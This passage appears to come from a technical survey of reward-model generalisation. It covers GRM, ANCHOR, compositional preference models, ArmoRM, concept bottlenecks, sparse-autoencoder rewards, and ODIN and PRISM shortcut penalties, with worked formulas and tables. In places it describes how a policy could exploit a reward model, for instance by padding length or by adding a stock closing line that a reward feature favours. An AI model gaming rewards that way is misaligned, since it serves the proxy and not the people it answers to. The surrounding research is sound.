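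Larger models gave similar results. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral and 40,000 pairs, GRM with a linear head raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.3%. With 400,000 pairs the gain was smaller, from 76.3% to 79.5%. When Yang and colleagues updated all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger dataset, GRM scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same starting model and data. GRM therefore helps more when comparisons are scarce, but still helps when there are plenty.

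The type of generation loss also mattered more when data were scarce. With 40,000 pairs, a DPO loss on the text-generation head gave 71.6% on HHH Alignment, while the simpler loss above gave 78.7%. With 400,000 pairs, the two scores differed by less than a point. The simpler loss never uses the rejected response, so its benefit can't come from learning the preferences a second time.

### GRM under optimisation

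Yang and colleagues repeated the gold reward experiment with 20,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling up to $n = 405$. With the 7-billion-parameter models, selection by GRM raised the gold reward by about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. When they trained a policy with PPO, the gold reward soon began to fall with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. GRM still performed well when they reversed a quarter of the training labels.

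In those tests, the prompts came from the same dataset as the reward model's training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained the reward models on one dataset and took the prompts for optimisation from another. With a 2-billion-parameter GRM, the gold reward still rose during PPO, but in best-of-n sampling it fell as $n$ increased. Optimised responses therefore seem to be harder for GRM when the prompts are also new. Zhang and colleagues also report that the generation loss and the reward loss conflict, which makes training unstable and sensitive to $\alpha$. They were proposing a rival method, and tested GRM only at 2 billion parameters.

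A generative reward model also avoids a random head, because it uses the language model's own output head. It reads two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B" to show which is better. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of model on Unified-Feedback and found that the one with a new head was more accurate in distribution, while the generative one was more accurate on RewardBench. Feature distortion would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues suggest instead that comparing two responses in one text is a harder and more varied task and so leads to less overfitting. The reward based on the word "Yes" in the previous section also used the original output head, but it did no better than a linear head under token-level shifts.

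### Penalising drift in the representations

Le and colleagues constrain the representations directly. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the language model during training and measures how far the reward model's representations have moved from it:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \big\| h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \big\|^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the reward model's last-layer representation at the $t$th token of the response, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's, $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each vector. The training loss is the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times this distance for each response in the pair. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and isn't needed afterwards.

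The study is about weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. It is meant to imitate people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. Le and colleagues trained a weak teacher with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. The teacher then labelled the other half with probabilities, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from those. If the teacher gave the first response a probability $q$ of being better and the student gave it $p$, the student's preference loss was

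$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The experiments used three helpfulness datasets, three harmlessness datasets, and two model families, Llama and Qwen. Each student was tested on new pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, with no further training.

For comparison, they trained strong models on the correct labels of each test dataset. The table shows how many points each kind of student fell short of these, on average. The last column is the part of the shortfall on other datasets that is due to the weak labels:

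| Method | Own dataset | Other datasets | Due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence-based training | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Naive training uses only the preference loss. The confidence-based method also rewards the student for confident predictions. In SEAM, the strong model writes principles and reasons that help the weak model choose a label.

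With naive training, the student scores just one point below a model trained on correct labels on its own dataset, but over six points below on other datasets. Most of that larger shortfall has little to do with the teacher, since a strong model trained on correct labels from the wrong dataset also falls short by 5.22 points on average. ANCHOR removes most of the remainder.

ANCHOR's average gain over naive training was 0.92 points on other datasets and 1.12 points on the student's own. It therefore improved learning from weak labels generally, with no special advantage out of distribution. The average gain on other datasets was about 1.5 points for helpfulness and less than 0.5 points for harmlessness. Le and colleagues did not apply the penalty to models trained on correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would help with ordinary human comparisons.

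Individual results varied widely. These are the accuracies of students trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets:

| Model family | Test dataset | Weak teacher | Naive | ANCHOR | Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
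| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 67.4% | 67.6% | 72.1% | 71.9% |

For Llama on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR recovered all of the improvement that correct labels would have provided. For Qwen on the same test, it did worse than the teacher, and changing the layer or the strength of the penalty did not help. Correct labels did not help Qwen there either, so the preference labels in HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful may reflect different criteria. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotation methods also differ.

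Le and colleagues tested whether simpler restraints would work as well as ANCHOR for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. Early stopping, a smaller LoRA correction and a penalty on changes to the weights all beat naive training on both outside datasets. The weight penalty did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (a gain over the teacher of 9.03 points against 7.93) but much worse on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19). Some of the benefit in this setting therefore comes from restraining training at all, whatever the method. With Qwen, early stopping and the smaller correction made the results worse.

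The gains also held under mild optimisation. When the Llama students had to choose the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts, those trained with ANCHOR picked the right one 2.2 percentage points more often than those trained naively, averaged over the three training datasets.

### Whether anchoring preserves useful information

Smaller drift would not matter if the preserved features had nothing to do with preferences. Le and colleagues therefore froze the trained Llama students and fitted a new linear head, or probe, to each one's representations, using correct labels from HelpSteer3. The probe's accuracy indicates how much information about preferences a linear head can extract:

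| Student | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| Confidence-based training | 70.19% | 58.96% | 70.05% |
| ANCHOR | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |

ANCHOR beat naive training by 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. The differences in accuracy therefore came partly from how useful the students' representations were, not only from the original heads. But ANCHOR beat the confidence-based student by only 0.99 and 0.20 points on the two outside datasets.

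These results don't establish that naive training destroyed features the original language model had, because Le and colleagues did not probe that model. If its representations scored about 75% on HelpSteer3, naive training would have lost information that ANCHOR kept. If they scored 65%, both students would have gained information, and ANCHOR would have gained more.

Less drift from the pretrained features does not always make a reward model more accurate. Le and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, and the weakest gave the best accuracy, although the strongest kept the representations closer to the original. This result and those for frozen backbones suggest that a reward model needs to change its features somewhat.

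### When the pretrained features are poor

All three remedies depend on the quality of the original features. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested this dependence outside reward modelling. They pretrained 278 small language models, identical except for their random seeds, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The training examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the out-of-distribution test did.

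After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' median accuracy on familiar examples was 89%, but each model's best accuracy on the mixed examples was between 7% and 50%. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates as features raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates gave no improvement. This is stronger evidence than the reward model studies provide, because Yang and Park changed the features directly and observed the effect.

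They also fine-tuned the models with a penalty on drift. Accuracy on familiar examples then ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that did well on them tended to do well on mixed examples too. Without the penalty, models with poor features had fitted the training data by reshaping those features. The penalty prevented this but didn't improve the features. If reward models behave similarly, a developer could tell from low in-distribution accuracy under a drift penalty that the base model is unsuitable, whereas ordinary training would hide the problem.

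In a test by Yang and Park, giving a language model better features helped more than preserving its existing ones. The test used Pythia-160M, a small public model, and questions that required combining two learned facts. The worst of ten versions of the model reached 22% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, between 24% and 29% with a penalty for drifting from its own representations, and 40% when trained to imitate a better version's representations.

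## Scoring a few named features and adding them up

GRM and ANCHOR protect a language model's pretrained features, but the reward head can still use any of them. A stricter prior makes the reward depend only on a few named qualities, so the comparisons are needed only to learn how much each one counts. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea with a formula short enough to work through by hand.

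### From ratings to a reward

A compositional preference model is a reward model with two parts: a language model that rates responses, and a weighted sum that combines the ratings. The rater reads the prompt and the response with an instruction, such as to judge whether the reply "is factually correct", and answers with a number from 1 to 10. It does this separately for 13 features:

- helpfulness, relevance, specificity and sufficient detail
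- factual accuracy and freedom from bias
- readability and ease of understanding
- grasp of the user's intent, context and individual preferences
- avoiding repetition and excessive length

On every scale, 10 is the best score. Go and colleagues added the number of tokens in the response as a fourteenth feature because it helped on one of their datasets. The rater is not trained on the comparisons.

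Each feature is then standardised by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If $s_c(x,y)$ is the standardised value of feature $c$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\, s_c(x,y)$$

Go and colleagues fit the 14 weights by logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, with a penalty on large weights. Training the smaller of their two raters as an ordinary reward model would adjust about 3 billion weights.

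One of their examples is a request for some history of the Mona Lisa. One response correctly attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci and places it in the Louvre. The other attributes it to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late eighteenth century. The rater, GPT-3.5, gave these responses 10 and 5 for factual accuracy. Accuracy ratings in the training data averaged about 4.0 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the standardised values are 1.69 and 0.28. The table shows the five features for which Go and colleagues list values:

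| Feature | Correct response | Invented response | Weight | Contribution to the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.187 | 0.264 |
| Helpfulness | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Grasp of context | 2.588 | −0.239 | 0.043 | 0.122 |
| Readability | 0.880 | 0.239 | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| Sufficient detail | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0.235 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.76. If the two responses tied on the other nine features, the predicted probability of preferring the correct one would be 68%. The reward is only as good as the ratings, and GPT-3.5 gave the invented history an above-average score for accuracy. If it had given both responses a 10 for accuracy, the probability would have been 62%.

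The weights are less informative than they look. When Go and colleagues instead used Flan-T5-XL, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, as the rater, the weight on grasp of context rose from 0.043 to 0.420, while helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037 and readability from 0.184 to −0.120. They describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between the two raters, but the rank correlation is only 0.27. Most of the features are positively correlated, so, as in the earlier example of quality and length, the comparisons determine their total weight much better than how it is divided among them.

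Length has a positive weight with both raters (0.101 and 0.075). Annotators may like longer answers, or length may be correcting for noise in the ratings, as in the two-feature example. The 13 ratings are capped at 10, but length has no upper limit. With the GPT-3.5 weights, a response ten standard deviations longer than average gains 1.01 from its length, more than the gap in the Mona Lisa example. The feature for excessive length has a weight of only 0.016. Reinforcement learning might exploit the reward for length, but Go and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling.

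### Tests against an ordinary reward model

As a baseline, Go and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model from Flan-T5-XL. They used 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 20,000 from SHP, in which people wrote the responses.

Go and colleagues first tested how much each kind of reward model depends on the sample of comparisons it is trained on. They trained two models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. A smaller version of Flan-T5 then wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. The first model of each kind chose the best of $n$ responses, and they compared its scores for the chosen responses with the second model's. As $n$ increased to 256, the scores of the two ordinary models diverged much more than those of the two compositional models. In a further test with smaller training sets, the compositional models agreed closely once they were trained on more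 than about 500 pairs.

The small number of weights explains this result. In the earlier formula for the variance of a predicted reward difference, the trace is 14 for familiar pairs, so the variance is $56/n$ for $n$ comparisons. The standard deviation is 0.07 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.33 with 500, which is still well below the 0.76 gap in the example. But reward models can be consistent without being accurate, since two that simply counted words would agree perfectly.

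The second test was a version of Gao and colleagues' gold reward experiment, with best-of-n sampling. Two public reward models based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, supplied the true rewards, one for each dataset. Each was trained on a larger collection that included its dataset. In the third test, each reward model chose the best of 16 responses, and the language model Claude 2 compared that response with one picked at random from the same 16.

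| Reward model | Gold correlation, HH-RLHF | Gold correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |

The gold correlation is the rank correlation, across values of $n$, between the average proxy reward and the average gold reward of the selected responses. The average proxy reward rises with $n because the proxy is used to select the responses. A correlation near 1 therefore means that the average gold reward kept rising too, and 0.057 means it had no consistent trend. The correlation doesn't measure agreement on individual responses. The GPT-3.5 results stop at $n = 16$ because of the cost, as rating all 25,600 responses on 13 features would have taken 332,800 calls to the model.

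The win rates are harder to interpret. With Flan-T5-XL, the compositional model's advantage on HH-RLHF is 0.154, or about 3.4 standard errors. On SHP it is 0.016 with a standard error of 0.058, so there is no evidence of a difference. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single run. Claude 2, rather than people, judged the responses. Its instructions to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail could favour the compositional model, because all four are among the 13 features.

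### Where the advantage comes from

Go and colleagues conclude that compositional models generalise better. They used the DeBERTa reward models to select responses, then measured how far the other models' scores diverged from the DeBERTa scores. The compositional models' scores diverged less. The experiment did not test models trained on HH-RLHF on pairs from another dataset, SHP, or the reverse.

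The best-of-n tests did include a response shift, because the reward models were trained on the datasets' responses and then scored Flan-T5's. For SHP, the shift was from human to machine writing, so the gold correlation on SHP is the paper's best evidence that a compositional model generalises better to unfamiliar responses.

It is less clear that the restriction to named features deserves the credit. Go and colleagues varied the number of features with Flan-T5-XL as the rater and measured win rates on HH-RLHF:

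| Reward | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.588 | 0.030 |
| Helpfulness rating alone | 0.707 | 0.030 |
| 3 features | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 features | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| All 14 features | 0.742 | 0.034 |
| DeBERTa reward model, more data | 0.829 | 0.050 |

Ranking responses by the helpfulness rating alone requires no comparisons, because any positive weight on a single feature gives the same ranking. This rating accounts for 0.119 of the compositional model's 0.154 advantage, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a pretrained language model's judgements. The remaining 0.035 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.045, so this experiment can't show that splitting the question into parts adds anything.

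Go and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Their preference data may have been too small for ordinary training, while a prompted model draws on what it learned from a huge body of text. Their scaling results support this. With the same features and 10,000 comparisons, the win rate and the agreement with the DeBERTa model both rose steadily as the rater grew from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The rater's exact instructions mattered less. Paraphrasing them changed the win rate from 0.742 to 0.717, within the margin of error.

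However, the ordinary reward model started from the same pretrained Flan-T5-XL, so the same knowledge was available in both cases. Training used it differently, since prompting leaves the language model unchanged, while fine-tuning may have distorted its features. Isolating the effect of naming the features would require a third model that learned 14 weights on unnamed features of the frozen language model, which Go and colleagues did not include.

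With more training data, the DeBERTa reward model in the last row had the highest win rate on HH-RLHF, even though its features were unrestricted and its underlying language model was smaller. Its lead over the compositional Flan-T5-XL model is 1.4 standard errors, so the ranking is uncertain. On SHP the two scored 0.619 and 0.580, again within the margin of error. These results give no evidence that a restricted model would keep its advantage over an ordinary one when comparisons are plentiful.

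### Finding the features automatically

Someone has to write the list of features. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had language models do it. GPT-4o compares each text in a dataset with five others and proposes five descriptions that set it apart. Clustering removes near-duplicates, and a filter drops descriptions that fit fewer than 5% of the texts. The method then builds the list $\phi$ one description at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the average perplexity of the texts:

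$$\mathrm{PPL}(D \mid \phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{PPL}\big(x_i \mid \phi(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the set of descriptions that are true of text $x_i$, and another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, computes the perplexity. A feature scores well if knowing it makes the text easier to predict.

Bravansky and colleagues applied this to 1,000 preferred responses from each of HH-RLHF and SHP and obtained 50 features for each dataset. GPT-4 rated responses on these features from 1 to 10, and a linear model learned the weights. They compared the results with the 14 features from the original study:

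| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 14 | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| Top 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Top 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Top 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

Adding automatic features raised accuracy on both datasets but not win rates. On SHP, the model with 50 features was the most accurate and had the lowest win rate. The model with five features was the most consistent across training samples, and Bravansky and colleagues think the models with more features fitted noise. The variance formula is consistent with this, since 50 weights give 3.6 times as much variance as 14.

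Perplexity is a doubtful guide to what people value. A description of a text's topic can make its words much easier to predict, but it rarely helps to choose between two responses to the same prompt, because they usually share a topic. There is also little evidence of how the method handles out-of-distribution responses. Each feature list came from the reward model's training dataset, and the test of generalisation again measured agreement with the DeBERTa reward models.

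A rater's standard for a 7 may also drift from one response to the next. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a scoring method that avoids absolute ratings. For each dimension, a language model makes about 30 pairwise judgements per option, seeing every pair in both orders. The method keeps only the judgements that agree in both orders and fits a Bradley–Terry model to turn them into scores. A penalised linear regression then uses the scores as its features. Less noise in the features should leave less error for a shortcut such as length to correct.

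### Reward heads trained on labelled ratings

Calling a language model 13 times for every response is slow. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that computes all its named scores from one hidden representation. Wang and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as an ordinary reward model, froze it, and fitted 19 linear heads to ratings from eight datasets. Human annotators had rated some responses for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and GPT-4 had rated others for truthfulness and honesty. Other heads cover safety and five qualities of code.

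Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

$\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, so the correction depends on that dataset. Suppose the helpfulness and verbosity scores there have equal variance and a Pearson correlation of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the verbosity score from the helpfulness score removes the correlation. If the two scores have a correlation of only 0.2 on a new policy's responses, and their variances are still equal, the corrected score has a correlation of −0.38 with verbosity and penalises long answers for no good reason.

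A small network called a gate combines the corrected scores. It reads the representation of the prompt and produces 19 weights that are non-negative and add up to one, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept everything else frozen. The final reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big\langle w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbosity}},\ h_{x,y} \big\rangle$$

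where $w_i$ is the $i$th head, apart from constant terms. For any one prompt, this is still a linear head on a hidden representation. The gate selects the head, and its choice is limited to mixtures of 19 labelled directions. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, points out that ArmoRM consequently has no single reward direction. For aggregate analyses the library uses the plain average of the 19 heads as an approximation.

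ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the reward model it was built on. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on harder chat and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs about steps in mathematical solutions and 50,000 about code. Wang and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary reward model trained on the same additional data, so some of the gain may come from that data rather than the 19 heads. They mainly aimed to make rewards interpretable and did not test a controlled distribution shift.

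Zhang and colleagues, who found that GRM's gold reward fell in best-of-n sampling on new prompts, tested labelled heads more directly. They trained one set of models only on attribute ratings and another set with two kinds of head on the same representation. In the second set, a Bradley–Terry head learned from comparisons while the attribute heads learned from ratings, and training minimised the sum of the two losses. The table shows RewardBench accuracy when the reward is the average of the attribute heads:

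| Base model | Source of ratings | Attribute heads alone | With Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 66.0% | 79.9% |

The smaller model's attribute heads did no better than guessing when trained on UltraFeedback's 240,000 rated responses. An ordinary reward model trained from the same Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons scored 68.2%. Using named qualities therefore doesn't guarantee good generalisation when a small model has to learn to measure them.

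Zhang and colleagues optimised against these reward models on new prompts. With joint training, the gold reward kept rising under both PPO and best-of-n sampling. Training the two kinds of reward model separately and averaging their scores worked less well, and with best-of-n sampling it did worse than the ordinary reward model alone.

In these tests, the jointly trained Bradley–Terry head did about as well alone as it did combined with the attribute heads. The reward could therefore benefit from named scores without being a sum of them. The ratings seem to have improved the shared representation, much as the text-generation loss does in GRM. This use of attributes is a softer prior than the compositional model's, because the Bradley–Terry head can still learn from the comparisons about qualities that the named attributes don't cover.

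This approach may need relatively few ratings. Zhang and colleagues added a gate like ArmoRM's to a jointly trained model with 8 billion parameters. The model averaged 90.4% on the four main RewardBench categories, the same as ArmoRM, using 20,000 rated responses instead of 585,400.

### Choosing which concepts to label

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, tried to reduce the cost of labels by selecting them one at a time. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its answer only on those. Theirs has ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. One small network predicts the concept scores from a language model's representation of the prompt and response, and another sets each concept's weight from the prompt. Both networks train together on overall preferences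 and on GPT-4o's labels of which response is better on a given concept.

The network predicts a range for each concept score as well as a best guess, and the method uses these ranges to choose which labels to request. It requests the label with the highest expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two plausible versions of the model both give a 50% chance that the first response is more coherent, the gain is zero because their predictions are the same. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits because a label would help to decide between them.

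Selecting labels this way improved concept accuracy faster than random selection, while accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. All the tests used UltraFeedback, so they measured interpretability and the amount of labelling needed, but not transfer.

Laguna and colleagues chose Llama 2 because it was released before UltraFeedback. When they used newer language models that had probably seen the dataset in pretraining, concept labels brought no improvement. ArmoRM's frozen representations also come from a model that had already learned from preference data, so some of the accuracy of its named heads may come from that earlier training.

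Joint training also weakens the bottleneck. If a "coherence" score predicts preferences better when it also tracks length, the preference loss will push it to do so, and the concept labels only partly prevent this. The reward would still be a sum of ten named scores, but the "coherence" score would partly measure length.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The methods above name the features and then learn to measure them. A sparse autoencoder finds features first, and researchers name them afterwards. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden representation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. In one common version,

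$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The TopK function keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. After training, many entries of $z$ each respond to a recognisable theme.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM on such features. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using ordinary web text. They then removed the later layers, froze the encoder and added a linear head, so that the reward is $\sum_i w_i z_i$. They trained the head and the layers below the encoder on 80,000 comparisons. The encoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. SARM therefore restricts the form of the reward much more than the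 number of features it can depend on.

GPT-4o named each feature based on the texts that activated it most. A feature for harmful advice had a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations had a positive weight. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the rewards of safe responses to safety prompts and left other rewards nearly unchanged. But the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature included a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. A developer who saw only the feature's name would not know that a policy could earn that part of the reward by adding the line to every answer.

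SARM scored well on RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| SARM | 73.6% |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5% |
| SARM, randomly initialised encoder | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, ordinary | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM | 66.5% |

The autoencoder in SARM trained only on the last token of each sentence, which should favour features of whole statements over features of single words. The random encoder had the same size, so the 5.2-point difference comes from the pretrained features and not from additional parameters. The difference is evidence that these features improve accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, though RewardBench 2 doesn't separate prompt shifts from response shifts. The layers below the frozen encoder continued to train, so what activates a feature can still change.

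Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, kept the whole language model frozen, which allows a cleaner comparison. They took a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and found the 128 features that were most overrepresented in preferred responses and the 128 most overrepresented in rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in the space of hidden representations. The reward model measures how far a response's representation points along each of the 256 directions, and a small network turns these measurements into a reward. Only about 1,000 comparisons were available for training on each task. Accuracy on held-out pairs depended little on the choice of input:

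| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Using random directions instead of the selected ones lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, so most of the in-distribution accuracy came from the frozen language model. Similarly, most of the compositional model's win rate came from its rater.

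Liu and colleagues then used the reward models to filter new responses. They had a policy generate a good and a bad answer to each question, discarded the pairs in which the reward model ranked the bad answer higher, and trained the policy on the rest. Policies trained with the 256 selected directions scored 79.9%, 60.4% and 65.2% on the three tasks, against 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9% with the full representation. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to features that are more stable under a change of distribution. The differences are small, and they report no margins of error. They also report no policies trained with random directions, so the gain could come from using fewer inputs, whatever those inputs represent.

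## Training the reward to ignore shortcuts

A developer can also specify what the reward must not depend on and let the reward model learn the rest from the comparisons. The goal is invariance, meaning that two responses that differ only in a shortcut, such as length or flattery, should get the same reward.

Most methods require the developer to name each shortcut in advance and measure it in every training response. A few are designed to identify shortcuts from the comparisons alone.

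The PRISM method described below is unrelated to PRISM, the preference dataset used in the memorisation study. Some papers use "inductive bias" to mean a shortcut that a reward model has learned, rather than the usual sense of an assumption built into the training method.

### A separate head for length

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) targets one shortcut, response length. It puts two linear heads on the same hidden representation and trains the sum of their rewards to fit the comparisons. Extra loss terms push one head's reward to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy with the other one.

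But a reward with no correlation with length does not necessarily ignore length. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.95 in the training pairs, as in the earlier two-feature example. A reward equal to quality would have the same correlation with length, so the penalty would count against it. The combination with zero correlation is quality minus 0.95 times length, which penalises long responses. The table shows how often it ranks test pairs in the correct order of quality:

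| Correlation in test pairs | Equal weights on quality and length | Zero correlation with length in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0 | 75% | 76% |
| −0.95 | 55% | 95% |

The penalty has reversed the error, not removed it. In practice, the penalty is softer and the correlation is usually weaker. With a training correlation of 0.5, the zero-correlation reward would correctly rank 83% of pairs like those in training and 85% of pairs in which quality and length are independent.

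### Penalties for several named shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the idea to several shortcuts at once. Their PRISM method measures length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as tone and sycophancy from 0 to 10. Write $\phi_j(x,y)$ for the $j$th measurement and $\Delta r$ for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

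$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\phi_j(x,y^+) - \phi_j(x,y^-)\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one, $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off, and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and the $j$th measurement over a training batch.

$K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar measurements and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it makes training push harder on matched pairs, where the shortcuts can't explain the annotator's choice. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, the subtraction strengthens the push from 0.27 to at most 0.29.

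The theory behind $K$ treats changes such as lengthening a response as a group of transformations, which can be combined and undone. Averaging a kernel, or measure of similarity, over all of these transformations gives a group-invariant kernel, whose value stays the same when a response becomes longer or changes tone. But the $K$ used in training depends only on the shortcut measurements and changes whenever they do, so the theory gives little assurance about the trained reward model.

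The correlation penalty has a different weakness, because it pools responses to different prompts. Suppose two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and rewards of 0 and 1, while two responses to another prompt have 300 and 400 words and rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation across all four is zero, yet the longer response gets the higher reward for both prompts. Bradley–Terry training depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a reward model can reduce the penalty by shifting all of a prompt's rewards up or down together while still preferring longer responses.

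Ye and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this loss on about 800,000 comparisons and tested it on two benchmarks it had not trained on. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for GRM. The other benchmark, RM-Bench, presents correct and incorrect responses in several styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the Hard split. The PRISM model had the highest average of 13 reward models, at 71.0%. But on the Hard split, where ignoring style should help most, it scored 46.9%, and five other models did better, with the best scoring 53.0%. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

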